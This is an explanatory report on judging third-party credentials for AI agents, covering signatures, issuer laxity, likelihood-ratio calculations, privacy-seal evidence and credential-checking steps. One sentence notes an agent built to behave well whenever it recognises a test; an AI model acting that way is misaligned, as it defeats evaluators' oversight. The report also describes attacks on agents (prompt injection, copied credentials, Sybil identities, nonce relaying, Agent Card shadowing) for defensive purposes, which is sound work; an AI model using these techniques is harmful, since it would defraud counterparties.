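# Third-party credentials for AI agents: what they are worth and how to judge who issues them

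## What a credential says about an AI agent, and who issues it

An AI agent is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, acting on someone's behalf. Its operator is whoever runs it and answers for it. A company that operates every agent in a system can inspect all of them, but it can't inspect other companies' agents when its own agents deal with them. Some agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. One proposed remedy is the old practice of having a third party vouch for a stranger. An attestation is a statement that one party makes about another so that others can rely on it. A credential is an attestation in a signed, machine-checkable form that an agent can present.

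Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent has a budget and a list of parts. An agent it has never dealt with, writing for a supplier nobody at the manufacturer knows, offers the parts at a good price and asks for a deposit. It sends two credentials with the offer. The first reads "created by Company X", which is a well-known AI developer. The second reads "passed a safety test" and is signed by a testing laboratory.

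The issuer makes and signs a credential. Company X issued the first one here, and the laboratory issued the second. The supplier's agent is the holder, which keeps the credentials and presents them. The relying party is whoever decides whether to act on them, which here is the buying agent or, more realistically, the person who wrote the rules it follows. The issuer and the relying party need never have been in contact. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank likens this type of credential to a sealed letter of authority that the recipient can check even without a network connection, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

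### What a digital signature shows

A credential carries its issuer's digital signature. The issuer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the credential's text to produce the signature, a string of characters, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the text. The test fails if even one character of the text has changed, and in practice nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows whose key signed the credential and that the text has not changed since.

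A signature on a credential does not show that its contents are true. A company can sign a false statement, and a laboratory can sign an honest account of a badly designed test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a weather report, where cryptographic tools can guarantee that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. The paper adds that a trustworthy source is often a strong indication of trustworthy data. For the same reason, much of judging a credential consists of assessing its issuer.

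Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, list four conditions that must hold before someone can trust information that arrives with an agent:

1. The information received is the same as the information its author created.
2. The claimed author really is the author.
3. The information belongs to the agent in question.
4. The recipient trusts the author.

A signature meets the first two conditions. The third needs a binding, a link that shows a credential belongs to the agent presenting it. A signed file alone has no binding, so a fraudster can copy an honest supplier's credentials and present them. The paper sets aside the fourth condition and the accuracy of the information, which even a trusted author can get wrong. These are the harder questions for the buyer with a deposit at stake.

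Much of what agents show each other today comes from their own operators, not from a third party. Under A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, an operator can publish and sign an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills and address. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, point out that the signature protects only the card's integrity, and that A2A leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols. A signed card from the supplier would show that nobody had tampered with the supplier's description of itself. That is useful to a buyer searching for someone who sells parts, but it is weak evidence about a stranger, because a dishonest operator can write the same card as an honest one. DataDome, a bot-detection company, found that roughly 80 per cent of the websites it tested let spoofed agent identities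 through, according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*.

### Four kinds of claim

What the buyer can learn from a credential depends first on what kind of claim it contains.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it concerns | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Created by Company X" | The model, or the whole agent | A swapped or retrained model |
| Properties or test results | "Passed a safety test" | The model, instructions and tools at the time of the test | A change to any of them |
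| Authority | "May sell for this supplier, up to €50,000 an order" | The agent's relation to the person or firm it acts for | Withdrawal of the permission |
| Past conduct | "400 orders delivered, 3 disputed" | The identity under which the agent traded | Later conduct, or a new operator |

A claim about who created an AI agent may cover only its model. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model (its learned parameters, or weights, and its training record) from that of an agent, which also depends on its instructions, its tools and the credentials its operator has assigned to it. Company X may have trained the model while somebody else wrote the instructions. A fraudster and an honest supplier can rent the same model, so if "created" refers only to the model, a credential stating that Company X created the agent is true for both.

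Existing systems are weakest at establishing what an agent is authorized to do. Biometric Update reports that the World Bank rated public infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. It rated the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built". Estonia plans to issue agents official identity codes that would carry limits on their authority. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives the government's examples: an agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit.

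Knowing an agent's origin and authority does not show how it will behave. A focus group that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, set up in 2026 bases its work on this distinction between identity and trustworthiness. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, identity covers which agent is acting, which organisation deployed it and whom it represents, while trustworthiness covers whether it will stay within approved bounds. Only test results and past conduct bear directly on trustworthiness. The buyer in the example has one credential for identity and one for trustworthiness but none for authority, so it does not yet know whether this agent may sell anything for the supplier it names.

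### The proposals the field starts from

In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. The ID would contain a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which could describe behaviour (earlier incidents), properties (the results of evaluations), context (the instructions the system runs under) or relationships (which other instances it has created). For a first version, they suggested including only the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents, and links to parent and child instances.

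One of its scenarios resembles the buyer's position. A user about to deal with another person's agent worries about prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an agent's input and the agent follows them. A trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history while the agent runs, finds no injection and adds a certification to the agent's ID. This reduces privacy, since the third party sees the whole history.

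The paper describes several problems with IDs. The attributes they list can go out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published at launch. People who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue an ID, and a holder can lend an ID to someone else. It is also unclear what information in an ID would justify refusing to deal with its holder. The paper recommends limited experiments in settings where an AI system could have a large effect, such as financial transactions.

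A year later Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treated certification as a subject of its own, covering the tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about agents. They define verifying to include checking both the claim and whether it matches the agent at hand. A certificate might cover, for example, the tools an agent can access, its capabilities after any modification since training, how much autonomy it is authorised to exercise, or how it handles sensitive information. Stronger agents may be better at prompt-injecting weaker ones, so a cautious user might use capability certificates to limit her agent to dealing with agents no stronger than itself. Users, deployers or outside auditors could make these claims, and the paper leaves open who should make which.

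The paper's main caution is that a certificate should contain only claims that current science can support. It is doubtful, according to the paper, that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and a certificate that implied otherwise would give a false sense of security. By this standard, it matters that the buyer's second credential is worded "passed a safety test," which reports a past event that a laboratory can know about, rather than "safe," which would be a prediction. The paper also warns that issuers may be incompetent or captured, or may skip their checks altogether, as the website-privacy certifier TRUSTe often did.

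### Why an agent is unlike a certified person or firm

Certification of people depends on facts that everyone takes for granted but that don't hold for AI agents. A surgeon has one body, her skill changes little from one day to the next, and if she loses her licence she cannot easily come back as someone else.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them and run the copies side by side. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to particular hardware. The phrase "this agent" in a credential may therefore refer to many instances. Even instances with the same model and supporting software may have different users and behave differently, which is why both papers by Chan and colleagues focus on individual instances.

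An agent is also easy to alter. The supplier can rewrite its instructions, connect a new tool or switch to another model overnight, and the laboratory's signature will still verify, because it covers the text of the credential, not the agent's current state. An attacker can change the agent's behaviour by prompt injection without the supplier noticing. Even an unaltered agent can give different outputs to the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

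An operator whose agent has cheated its customers can retire the agent's name and start again under a new one, or run fifty names at once. Multiple identities that one party creates to look independent are called Sybil identities. Chan and colleagues cite a person who, by their account, defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts. Firms can also dissolve and re-form, but registration takes time and money and usually leaves somebody's name on a record. An agent has no legal personality, so a court cannot fine it and a professional body cannot strike it off. Any sanction has to apply to the person or company behind it, which is why many current schemes begin by tying the agent to a legal identity.

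### Who issues credentials in 2026

No single party sees the whole of an agent, and what an issuer can honestly attest depends on the part it sees.

Developers know which models they trained, on what data, and how those models did in the developers' own evaluations, but they generally do not know what instructions a customer has added since. Most of what they publish about a model is unsigned. Otsuka and colleagues class the model card, a summary of training data, intended use and evaluation results, as a disclosure that gives no cryptographic guarantee about the model actually in use. Certificate companies see a market for such guarantees. DigiCert is offering cryptographic verification of agents and of the integrity of models, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM*. Signing helps a developer defend against impostors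 and lets its customers' agents in where they would otherwise be refused.

The operator knows most about the agent as it runs today, including its latest changes, but it also has the most to gain from a flattering statement. A claim that an operator signs about its own agent is close to an Agent Card. The identity company Socure has a product that partly addresses this conflict of interest. Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026) reports that operators will issue credentials to their agents, each tying the agent to a person or business whose identity Socure has verified. General availability is due in the first quarter of 2027. Socure independently checks the person or business, but only the operator vouches for the agent's instructions and tools.

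The best-known payment-based initiatives are Visa's TAP, Mastercard's Agent Pay and Google's AP2. A payment network can know whether an account exists, whether its owner approved a payment and how often customers dispute a merchant's charges. It profits when agents make more purchases with less fraud. These initiatives mostly protect sellers from bad buyers. The manufacturer in the example is worried about bad suppliers, so a supplier's record of disputed charges would be more useful to it than proof that an agent can pay.

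Test laboratories and auditors can know how the version of an agent they received performed in the tests they ran. The business is young, and one of the closer examples is the research firm Celent's 2026 "accreditation" of three products from the identity company Shufti. Accreditation usually means a higher body's finding that an issuer is fit to issue credentials, but Celent was assessing products. The assessment covered multi-step execution, proactive operation, adaptive decision-making and autonomous task completion, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti combines agent credentials, trust scores and biometrics in new KYA tool*. These criteria measure how agentic a product is, so the badge is not a safety result. Assessors gain fees and standing, and they have a reason to be lenient when the firm under test pays them.

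Governments keep the registers of people and companies that other issuers want to link their agents to. China has gone furthest in practice. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the country released seven national standards for connecting agents in July 2026, and that more than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes at the launch event. An official at the market regulator said the reasons included impersonation and the lack of a uniform way to trace agents, according to *大陸AI代理取得「身分證」…不遠了* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Identity codes let a state trace agents, and the state gains influence if other countries adopt its standard, but a code doesn't show that an agent behaves well. Under Estonia's plan, a code wouldn't give an agent rights either. *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay by Ilves (2026),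 corrects headlines that said it would and describes the scheme as an extension of the country's existing rules on delegated authority. The United States is at an earlier stage. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the US standards institute, NIST, was still looking for baseline requirements for trust in agents in November 2026.

Platforms and registries may have very little first-hand knowledge of an agent, but they can see who registers, who asks about whom and, on a marketplace, how each deal ended, which is commercially valuable information. According to Indicio, an identity company that sells a rival approach, whoever keeps a central list of agents learns of every booking an agent makes and can charge for each check (Biometric Update, *Indicio*). Billions, a blockchain identity company, has built a more open registry. It gives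 each agent an encrypted identifier and lets others post public attestations about the agent, so that, in the company's words, "anyone can verify what is known about an agent without trusting the agent itself" (Biometric Update, *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy*, 2026).

On such a registry, another agent can issue the credential. An agent that has bought from the supplier before knows whether the parts arrived, which neither Company X nor the laboratory can know. But that agent may belong to the supplier or expect a favorable review in return. One operator can also use Sybil identities to control both the seller and the customers who vouch for it.

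## Calculating what a credential is worth

Call an agent sound if it will behave as the buyer needs. For the manufacturer, that means the parts arrive after it pays the deposit. A credential helps a buyer judge whether an agent is sound only if sound and unsound agents hold it at different rates, no matter who issues it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives this condition from the rules of probability and then tests it on privacy seals, the badges that websites display to show that a third party has approved their privacy practices.

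Even a true credential can fail this condition. "Created by Company X", for example, fails it if fraudsters and honest suppliers rent the company's models equally often.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a sound agent holds the credential divided by the chance that an unsound agent holds it. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) reports that forensic experts often use the same measure to explain the value of a DNA match. A ratio above 1 counts in the agent's favour, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the credential carries no information.

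To apply the ratio, the buyer needs to think in odds, which are the chance that the agent is sound divided by the chance that it isn't. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1, and an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after seeing the credential = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the laboratory's safety test passes 95 per cent of sound agents and 2 per cent of unsound ones, and half of the agents that apply are sound. These numbers, like the others in the worked example, are illustrative. If the laboratory honestly tests every applicant, the calculation has four steps:

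1. The odds before are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5.
3. The odds after are 1 × 47.5 = 47.5.
4. Odds convert back to a probability as odds / (odds + 1), so the chance that the holder is sound is 47.5 / 48.5, or 97.9 per cent.

Counting applicants gives the same answer. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 are sound and 500 are not. The laboratory passes 475 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones, so 475 of the 485 that pass, or 97.9 per cent, are sound.

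The chance that an agent that passed the test is sound depends on the base rate, which is the share of sound agents before anyone looks at credentials. Half of the applicants here are sound, so the chance is close to 98 per cent. If one applicant in ten is sound, the laboratory passes 95 sound agents and 18 unsound ones out of 1,000, and the chance drops to 84.1 per cent. Subtracting the 2 per cent of unsound agents that pass from 100 per cent gives nearly the right answer in the first case but not in the second, because it ignores the base rate.

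The ratio is still 47.5 in both cases. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors who interpret diagnostic tests, counts this as an advantage. Buyers can use the same ratio whether fraud is common or rare in their market, and only their starting odds will differ.

### How unchecked passes lower the ratio

Now suppose the laboratory doesn't test everyone. The improper-issue rate, c, is the share of applicants that an issuer passes without a proper check. A sound agent can get the credential by passing the real test, which has a chance of (1−c) × 0.95, or by being one of the unchecked share c. An unsound agent has the same two routes, but its chance of getting through the real test is only (1−c) × 0.02. The likelihood ratio becomes:

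[(1−c)0.95 + c] / [(1−c)0.02 + c]

At c = 5 per cent this is 0.9525 / 0.069, or 13.8. At c = 20 per cent it is 0.96 / 0.216, or 4.4. The ratio falls because unsound agents now pass 21.6 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, while sound agents pass about as often as before. Out of 1,000 applicants, the laboratory now passes 108 unsound agents instead of 10, and 100 of the 108 never took the test.

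| Improper-issue rate c | Ratio with the 95%/2% test | Ratio with a perfect test | Chance the holder is sound (95%/2% test), if half of applicants are | The same chance, if one applicant in ten is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | No limit | 97.9% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 31.9 | 100 | 97.0% | 78.0% |
| 5% | 13.8 | 20 | 93.2% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5 | 81.6% | 33.1% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 65.7% | 17.5% |

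The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/c, whatever the test, and the column for a perfect test follows from this limit. The top of the fraction is the chance that a sound agent gets the credential, so it is at most 1. The bottom is c plus the chance that an unsound agent is tested and passes anyway, so it is at least c.

A better test therefore can't make up for a lax issuer. With c at 20 per cent, replacing the laboratory's test with a perfect one would raise the ratio from 4.4 to 5 and the chance that the holder is sound from 81.6 to 83.3 per cent. Keeping the imperfect test and cutting c to 5 per cent would raise the ratio to 13.8. Laboratory error limits DNA evidence in the same way. If a profile occurs in one person in a billion, but a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, a reported match has a ratio of about 1,000 rather than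 a billion.

The formula assumes that unchecked passes fall equally on sound and unsound applicants, which favours the issuer. An operator that knows its agent would fail has a strong incentive to look for a branch office or friendly assessor that doesn't test. Suppose half the applicants are unsound and c is 5 per cent overall, but all the unchecked passes go to unsound agents. Then 10 per cent of unsound applicants skip the test, and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.118, or 8.1, compared with 13.8 when unchecked passes are spread evenly. The ratio still cannot exceed 1/c, provided that c is the rate of unchecked passes among unsound applicants.

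### What a second credential adds

Suppose a second laboratory also signs a safety credential for the supplier's agent. Its test is as good as the first's, and it too passes 20 per cent of applicants unchecked. If the two laboratories work independently, the buyer can multiply their ratios to get about 19.8 (4.44 × 4.44), which puts the chance that the agent is sound at 95.2 per cent. Two lax issuers can together exceed the limit of 5 that applies to each alone, because fewer than 5 per cent of unsound agents will get past both.

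Two credentials are independent if, among unsound agents, those with the first are no more likely than the others to get the second, and the same holds among sound agents. This condition fails completely if the second laboratory just reads the first one's test report and signs. Every agent with the first credential then gets the second, whether it is sound or not, so the second credential has a ratio of 1. The total stays at 4.4, even though the buyer sees valid signatures from two different companies.

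Partial copying is closer to the second case than one might expect. Suppose the second laboratory copies the first report half of the time and otherwise does its own work. A sound agent that already holds the first credential then has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.98 chance of getting the second, and an unsound agent has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.216 = 0.608 chance. The second credential's ratio is therefore 1.6, and the total is 7.2. Copying at this rate has the same effect as an improper-issue rate of 50 per cent, so the second ratio could not exceed 2 however careful the laboratory's own work was.

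The buyer should therefore find out which report each credential rests on before multiplying anything. Even separate tests can share a weakness, because an agent built by its operator to behave well whenever it recognises a test could pass both.

### Why the credential must cost unsound agents more

The calculation so far assumes a fixed mix of applicants, but operators choose whether to apply. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) found that a qualification people choose to acquire can show an employer who is productive, but only if acquiring it costs more for people who are less productive. If the cost is the same for everyone, everyone faces the same choice and makes it the same way.

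In his example, a worker in the low group is worth 1 to an employer and a worker in the high group is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the low group y and the high group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker in the low group nets 1 by skipping education and 2 − y\* by getting it, so she skips it if y\* is above 1. A worker in the high group nets 2 − y\*/2 by getting it, so she gets it if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive.

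Spence also described stable outcomes in which everyone gets the qualification, so it carries no information. If the groups are of equal size and everyone qualifies, the employer pays the average, 1.5. A worker without the qualification gets only 1, because the employer assumes that anyone unqualified is from the low group. As long as the requirement costs the low group less than 0.5, everyone keeps getting it. A cheap safety badge could end up the same way, with every supplier buying one because buyers would avoid any supplier without it.

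An application fee alone doesn't meet Spence's condition, since the fraudster and the honest supplier pay the same amount. A real test does, because unsound agents fail more often and have to apply again. Suppose each application costs €2,000 and its outcome is independent of earlier attempts. At the honest laboratory, a sound agent needs about 1.05 applications on average, costing €2,100, while an unsound one needs 50, costing €100,000. If the credential brings in €20,000 in profit, applying is worthwhile only for the sound agent's operator. At a lax laboratory with c = 20 per cent, the unsound agent needs 4.6 applications on average, costing about €9,300, so applying becomes profitable. The ratio of the two expected costs equals the likelihood ratio for one application, which is 47.5 at the honest laboratory and 4.4 at the lax one.

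Repeat applications also undermine the earlier calculation, which assumed that each agent applies only once. An unsound agent that applies ten times to the honest laboratory has an 18 per cent chance of passing at least once, which cuts the ratio from 47.5 to about 5. Because operators can return under new names, an issuer that doesn't tie applications to the operator may not notice that it has already failed the same agent nine times.

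Suppliers of unsound agents may also be keener to apply for a credential. A fraudster may be unable to sell anything without one, while a well-known supplier gains little from it. Economists call this adverse selection, where people know something about themselves that the other side doesn't and the worse risks are the ones who sign up. Adverse selection can push the likelihood ratio below 1, whereas unchecked passes alone can only pull it down towards 1, provided the test itself favours sound agents.

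Suppose five in six of all agents are sound, but an unsound agent is five times as likely to apply to the lax laboratory. Half of the applicants are then sound, as in the worked example, and 81.6 per cent of those that get the credential are sound. But without seeing a credential, a buyer would have put the chance that an agent is sound at 83.3 per cent. Over all agents, not just applicants, the ratio is 4.4 / 5, or 0.89, so the credential is weak evidence that its holder is unsound.

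### Edelman's study of web privacy seals

Edelman found the same pattern on the web, and it was stronger than in the invented example. He took roughly half a million popular websites from the records of a large US internet provider and noted which appeared on the member lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He judged the sites' behaviour by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

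| Seal | Rated sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without it | Likelihood ratio implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% | 2.4 |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of domain. He still found a difference, though a weaker one, when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which SiteAdvisor's software could flag for more reasons than simple pages.

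The favourable result for BBBOnLine is much less secure. It rests on three bad sites, and three more would have halved the ratio. The difference isn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds among the more complex sites, but his published estimate for those sites is negative and also not significant.

Edelman attributes the contrast between the programmes to how they checked applicants. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports and earned a fee only for the seals it granted. But BBBOnLine's careful checks limited its scale. It reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and closed the programme to new ones after Edelman had drafted his paper.

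Edelman suggests that a seal this poor can survive, with sites still paying for it, because some users are slow to learn to ignore it. Its good early members therefore lend credibility to the worse ones that join later. Archived member lists are consistent with this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from those earlier years, so he applied current ratings to the old lists and assumed that the sites hadn't changed.

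TRUSTe rejected the findings when Edelman posted an early version in 2006. TRUSTe (2006) stated on its blog that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site that did had to change something first. It objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It replied that, of four bad members Edelman had named, two had left the programme, one had been listed only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new review. Three days later TRUSTe (2006) pointed out that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

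Edelman had disclosed that role himself. He answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed members had held the seal for months, one for at least 8 and the other for at least 13, and that at least some of the sites listed in error had stayed on the list for 17 months or longer.

TRUSTe had a point when it objected to the study's measure, because its rules concerned privacy policies and user choice, and a member could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. The study shows that the seal was a bad guide to spam and spyware, which many visitors probably took it to cover, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. A buyer has the same problem if the laboratory's definition of "safe" has nothing to do with delivering parts.

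The 12 per cent rejection rate is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it doesn't show who was rejected. If half of all applicants were unsound and the issuer rejected only unsound ones, it would still have passed 76 per cent of the unsound applicants. Sound applicants would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as unsound ones.

### The numbers a buyer doesn't have

The arithmetic is simple, but its two most important inputs are mostly missing. There seem to be no published figures for the improper-issue rate of any issuer of AI agent credentials or for the share of agents that are sound.

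The closest published figure to c again comes from TRUSTe. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the company had failed to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement that the FTC (2015) finalised in March 2015. TRUSTe (2014) said it had missed less than 10 per cent of its scheduled reviews. Its chief executive added that the vast majority of the affected clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). The figure therefore measures late renewals rather than seals granted without any check, and it became public only because a regulator investigated.

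An outsider could estimate c by re-examining a random sample of credentials. If the sample contains 100 credentials and there was a proper check behind every one, the outsider can be about 95 per cent confident that c is below 3 per cent. This requires access to the issuer's records, which a single buyer will rarely get.

The base rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the group of agents. The share of sound agents among those that apply to a laboratory can differ from the share among those that write to a manufacturer unasked, offer a good price and want a deposit. The test's pass rates are also uncertain if the laboratory measured them on few agents. If it tested 50 agents known to be unsound and one passed, the observed rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent, and the ratio with an honest issuer could then be as low as 9.

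A buyer without these numbers can still work backwards from the confidence it needs. Suppose the manufacturer wants to be 95 per cent sure, or odds of 19 to 1, because of the size of the deposit. If half of applicants are sound, it needs a likelihood ratio of 19, so the laboratory's c can be no higher than about 3 per cent. If only one in ten is sound, the ratio must be 171, which this laboratory's credential could not reach even if the laboratory tested every applicant.

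## Checking a claim that an agent was created by Company X

A credential's likelihood ratio is only useful to the buyer if the supplier's agent is the one the issuer gave the credential to. Anyone can copy a signed file or write a new file with Company X's name on it, so the buyer has to rule out both before treating "created by Company X" as evidence. Software can do most of this checking automatically, but it is much harder to find out whether the agent still runs the model the credential describes.

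### What the credential contains

The Verifiable Credential is a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example in which a university confirms that someone is a graduate. The invented credential below has the same structure but omits a few technical lines.

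```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentOriginCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:company-x",
  "validFrom": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:supplier-agent",
    "createdBy": "Company X",
    "model": "X-Large",
    "modelVersion": "4.2"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
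    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4127"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-rdfc-2022",
    "verificationMethod": "did:example:company-x#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z4kQ...9Tf"
  }
}
```

The strings that begin with "did" are decentralized identifiers, or DIDs. A DID is a name created by its owner that points to a public file containing the owner's public keys. The `issuer` field contains Company X's DID, and the `id` field under `credentialSubject` contains the DID of the supplier's agent.

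The next three lines are the claims themselves. Terms such as `createdBy` are not part of W3C's standard vocabulary. Anyone can publish extra terms for a new type of credential, so the buyer has to look up whether Company X uses "created" to mean that it built the whole agent or only trained the model.

The remaining fields, which help the buyer check the claims, are two dates, a pointer to where Company X records withdrawn credentials, and the signature, with a note of which key made it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) cautions that the word "verifiable" does not imply that the claims are true.

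### Five checks in order

1. Find Company X's public key somewhere other than the agent, such as Company X's own website or a published list of accepted issuers. This catches a forged issuer. A fraudster can generate a new pair of keys, put Company X's name in the issuer field and sign, and the signature will pass if the buyer tests it with the key that the fraudster supplies.
2. Verify the signature. The buyer's software puts the text into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference, and computes a short fingerprint of it, known as a hash. It then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the hash. This catches altered text, such as a later expiry date or another agent's identifier.
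3. Check the dates and whether Company X has revoked the credential. This catches a credential that was once genuine but that Company X no longer stands behind. It works only if Company X finds out about the problem and acts on it.
4. Make the agent prove that it holds the key named in the credential. The buyer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The agent signs it with its private key, and the buyer tests the answer with the public key listed under the agent's DID. This catches a copied credential, because the copier has the file but not the private key. A recording of an old answer doesn't help the copier either, since the nonce is different each time.
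5. Compare the claim with the version that is now running. This catches an operator that has switched to another model since Company X signed.

The fourth check tests the binding between the credential and the agent. Skipping it can weaken the credential as evidence as much as a lax issuer would. Suppose the laboratory honestly tests everyone, which gives its safety credential a likelihood ratio of 47.5, but a fifth of the unsound agents that fail the test copy a credential from an agent that passed. A buyer that skips the fourth check will then accept 21.6 per cent of unsound agents (2 per cent that passed, plus a fifth of the other 98). The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.216, or 4.4.

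A fraudster can sometimes pass the fourth check without the key. They contact the honest supplier's agent, pretend to be the manufacturer, forward the manufacturer's nonce and send the signed answer back as their own. The manufacturer can prevent this by asking the agent to sign the offer with the same key, including the price and the bank account for the deposit. The fraudster can still forward the honest supplier's offer, but they can't change where the money goes. Indicio's design for purchases by agents similarly uses a signed mandate that ties the amount, the counterparty and the transaction together so that nobody can reuse it, according to Biometric Update.

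### Signed Agent Cards and signed web requests

The supplier might present a signed Agent Card instead of a credential. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A specified exactly how an operator signs a card and how a recipient checks it. Signing is still optional (specification.website, *A2A agent cards*).

A signature protects against what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which other agents send their requests. But a fraudster can still register a domain with a similar name and put a card and a matching key there. The signature will pass, because in Ghumare's sample code the buyer fetches the public key from the agent's own web domain. Ghumare therefore tells developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

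An agent can also sign each web request it sends, and the recipient checks the signature against a key that the operator has published. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a similar check on the agent being contacted. That agent proves that it holds the private key matching the public key published for its address in the internet's domain name directory. The proof does not authenticate a user, authorise an action or describe what the agent can do.

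| Format | Who signs | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C Verifiable Credential | A third party, such as Company X | The issuer made this claim about the holder of a particular key | Whether the claim is true and still current |
| Signed Agent Card | Usually the operator | Nobody has altered the operator's description of its agent | Who the operator is, and whether the description is accurate |
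| Signed web request | The agent or its operator | The request came from someone who holds the published key | Usually who made the agent, and what it may do |

If Company X runs the agent itself, a request signed with Company X's key is good evidence of origin. But this agent belongs to the supplier, so the buyer needs a statement from Company X. Of these three formats, only the credential is designed to carry such a statement.

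### Letting a language model run the checks

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this exchange, built by a team at TU Berlin. The team set up two security domains to represent two organisations, with two agents in each. In each domain, one agent issued a credential to the other. The two agents that received credentials then contacted each other over A2A, and each had to prove that it controlled its DID and present its credential. They looked up each other's public keys on a test ledger (a shared record that is hard to tamper with) run by the Province of British Columbia.

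Ordinary software did the cryptography, but the language model in each agent ran the procedure. It read instructions, decided the next step and passed the credentials between the other agent and the software. The team chose this design partly because a language model can interpret free-text claims. They also wanted to be able to relax the procedure through the instructions, for instance by letting only one side authenticate where appropriate.

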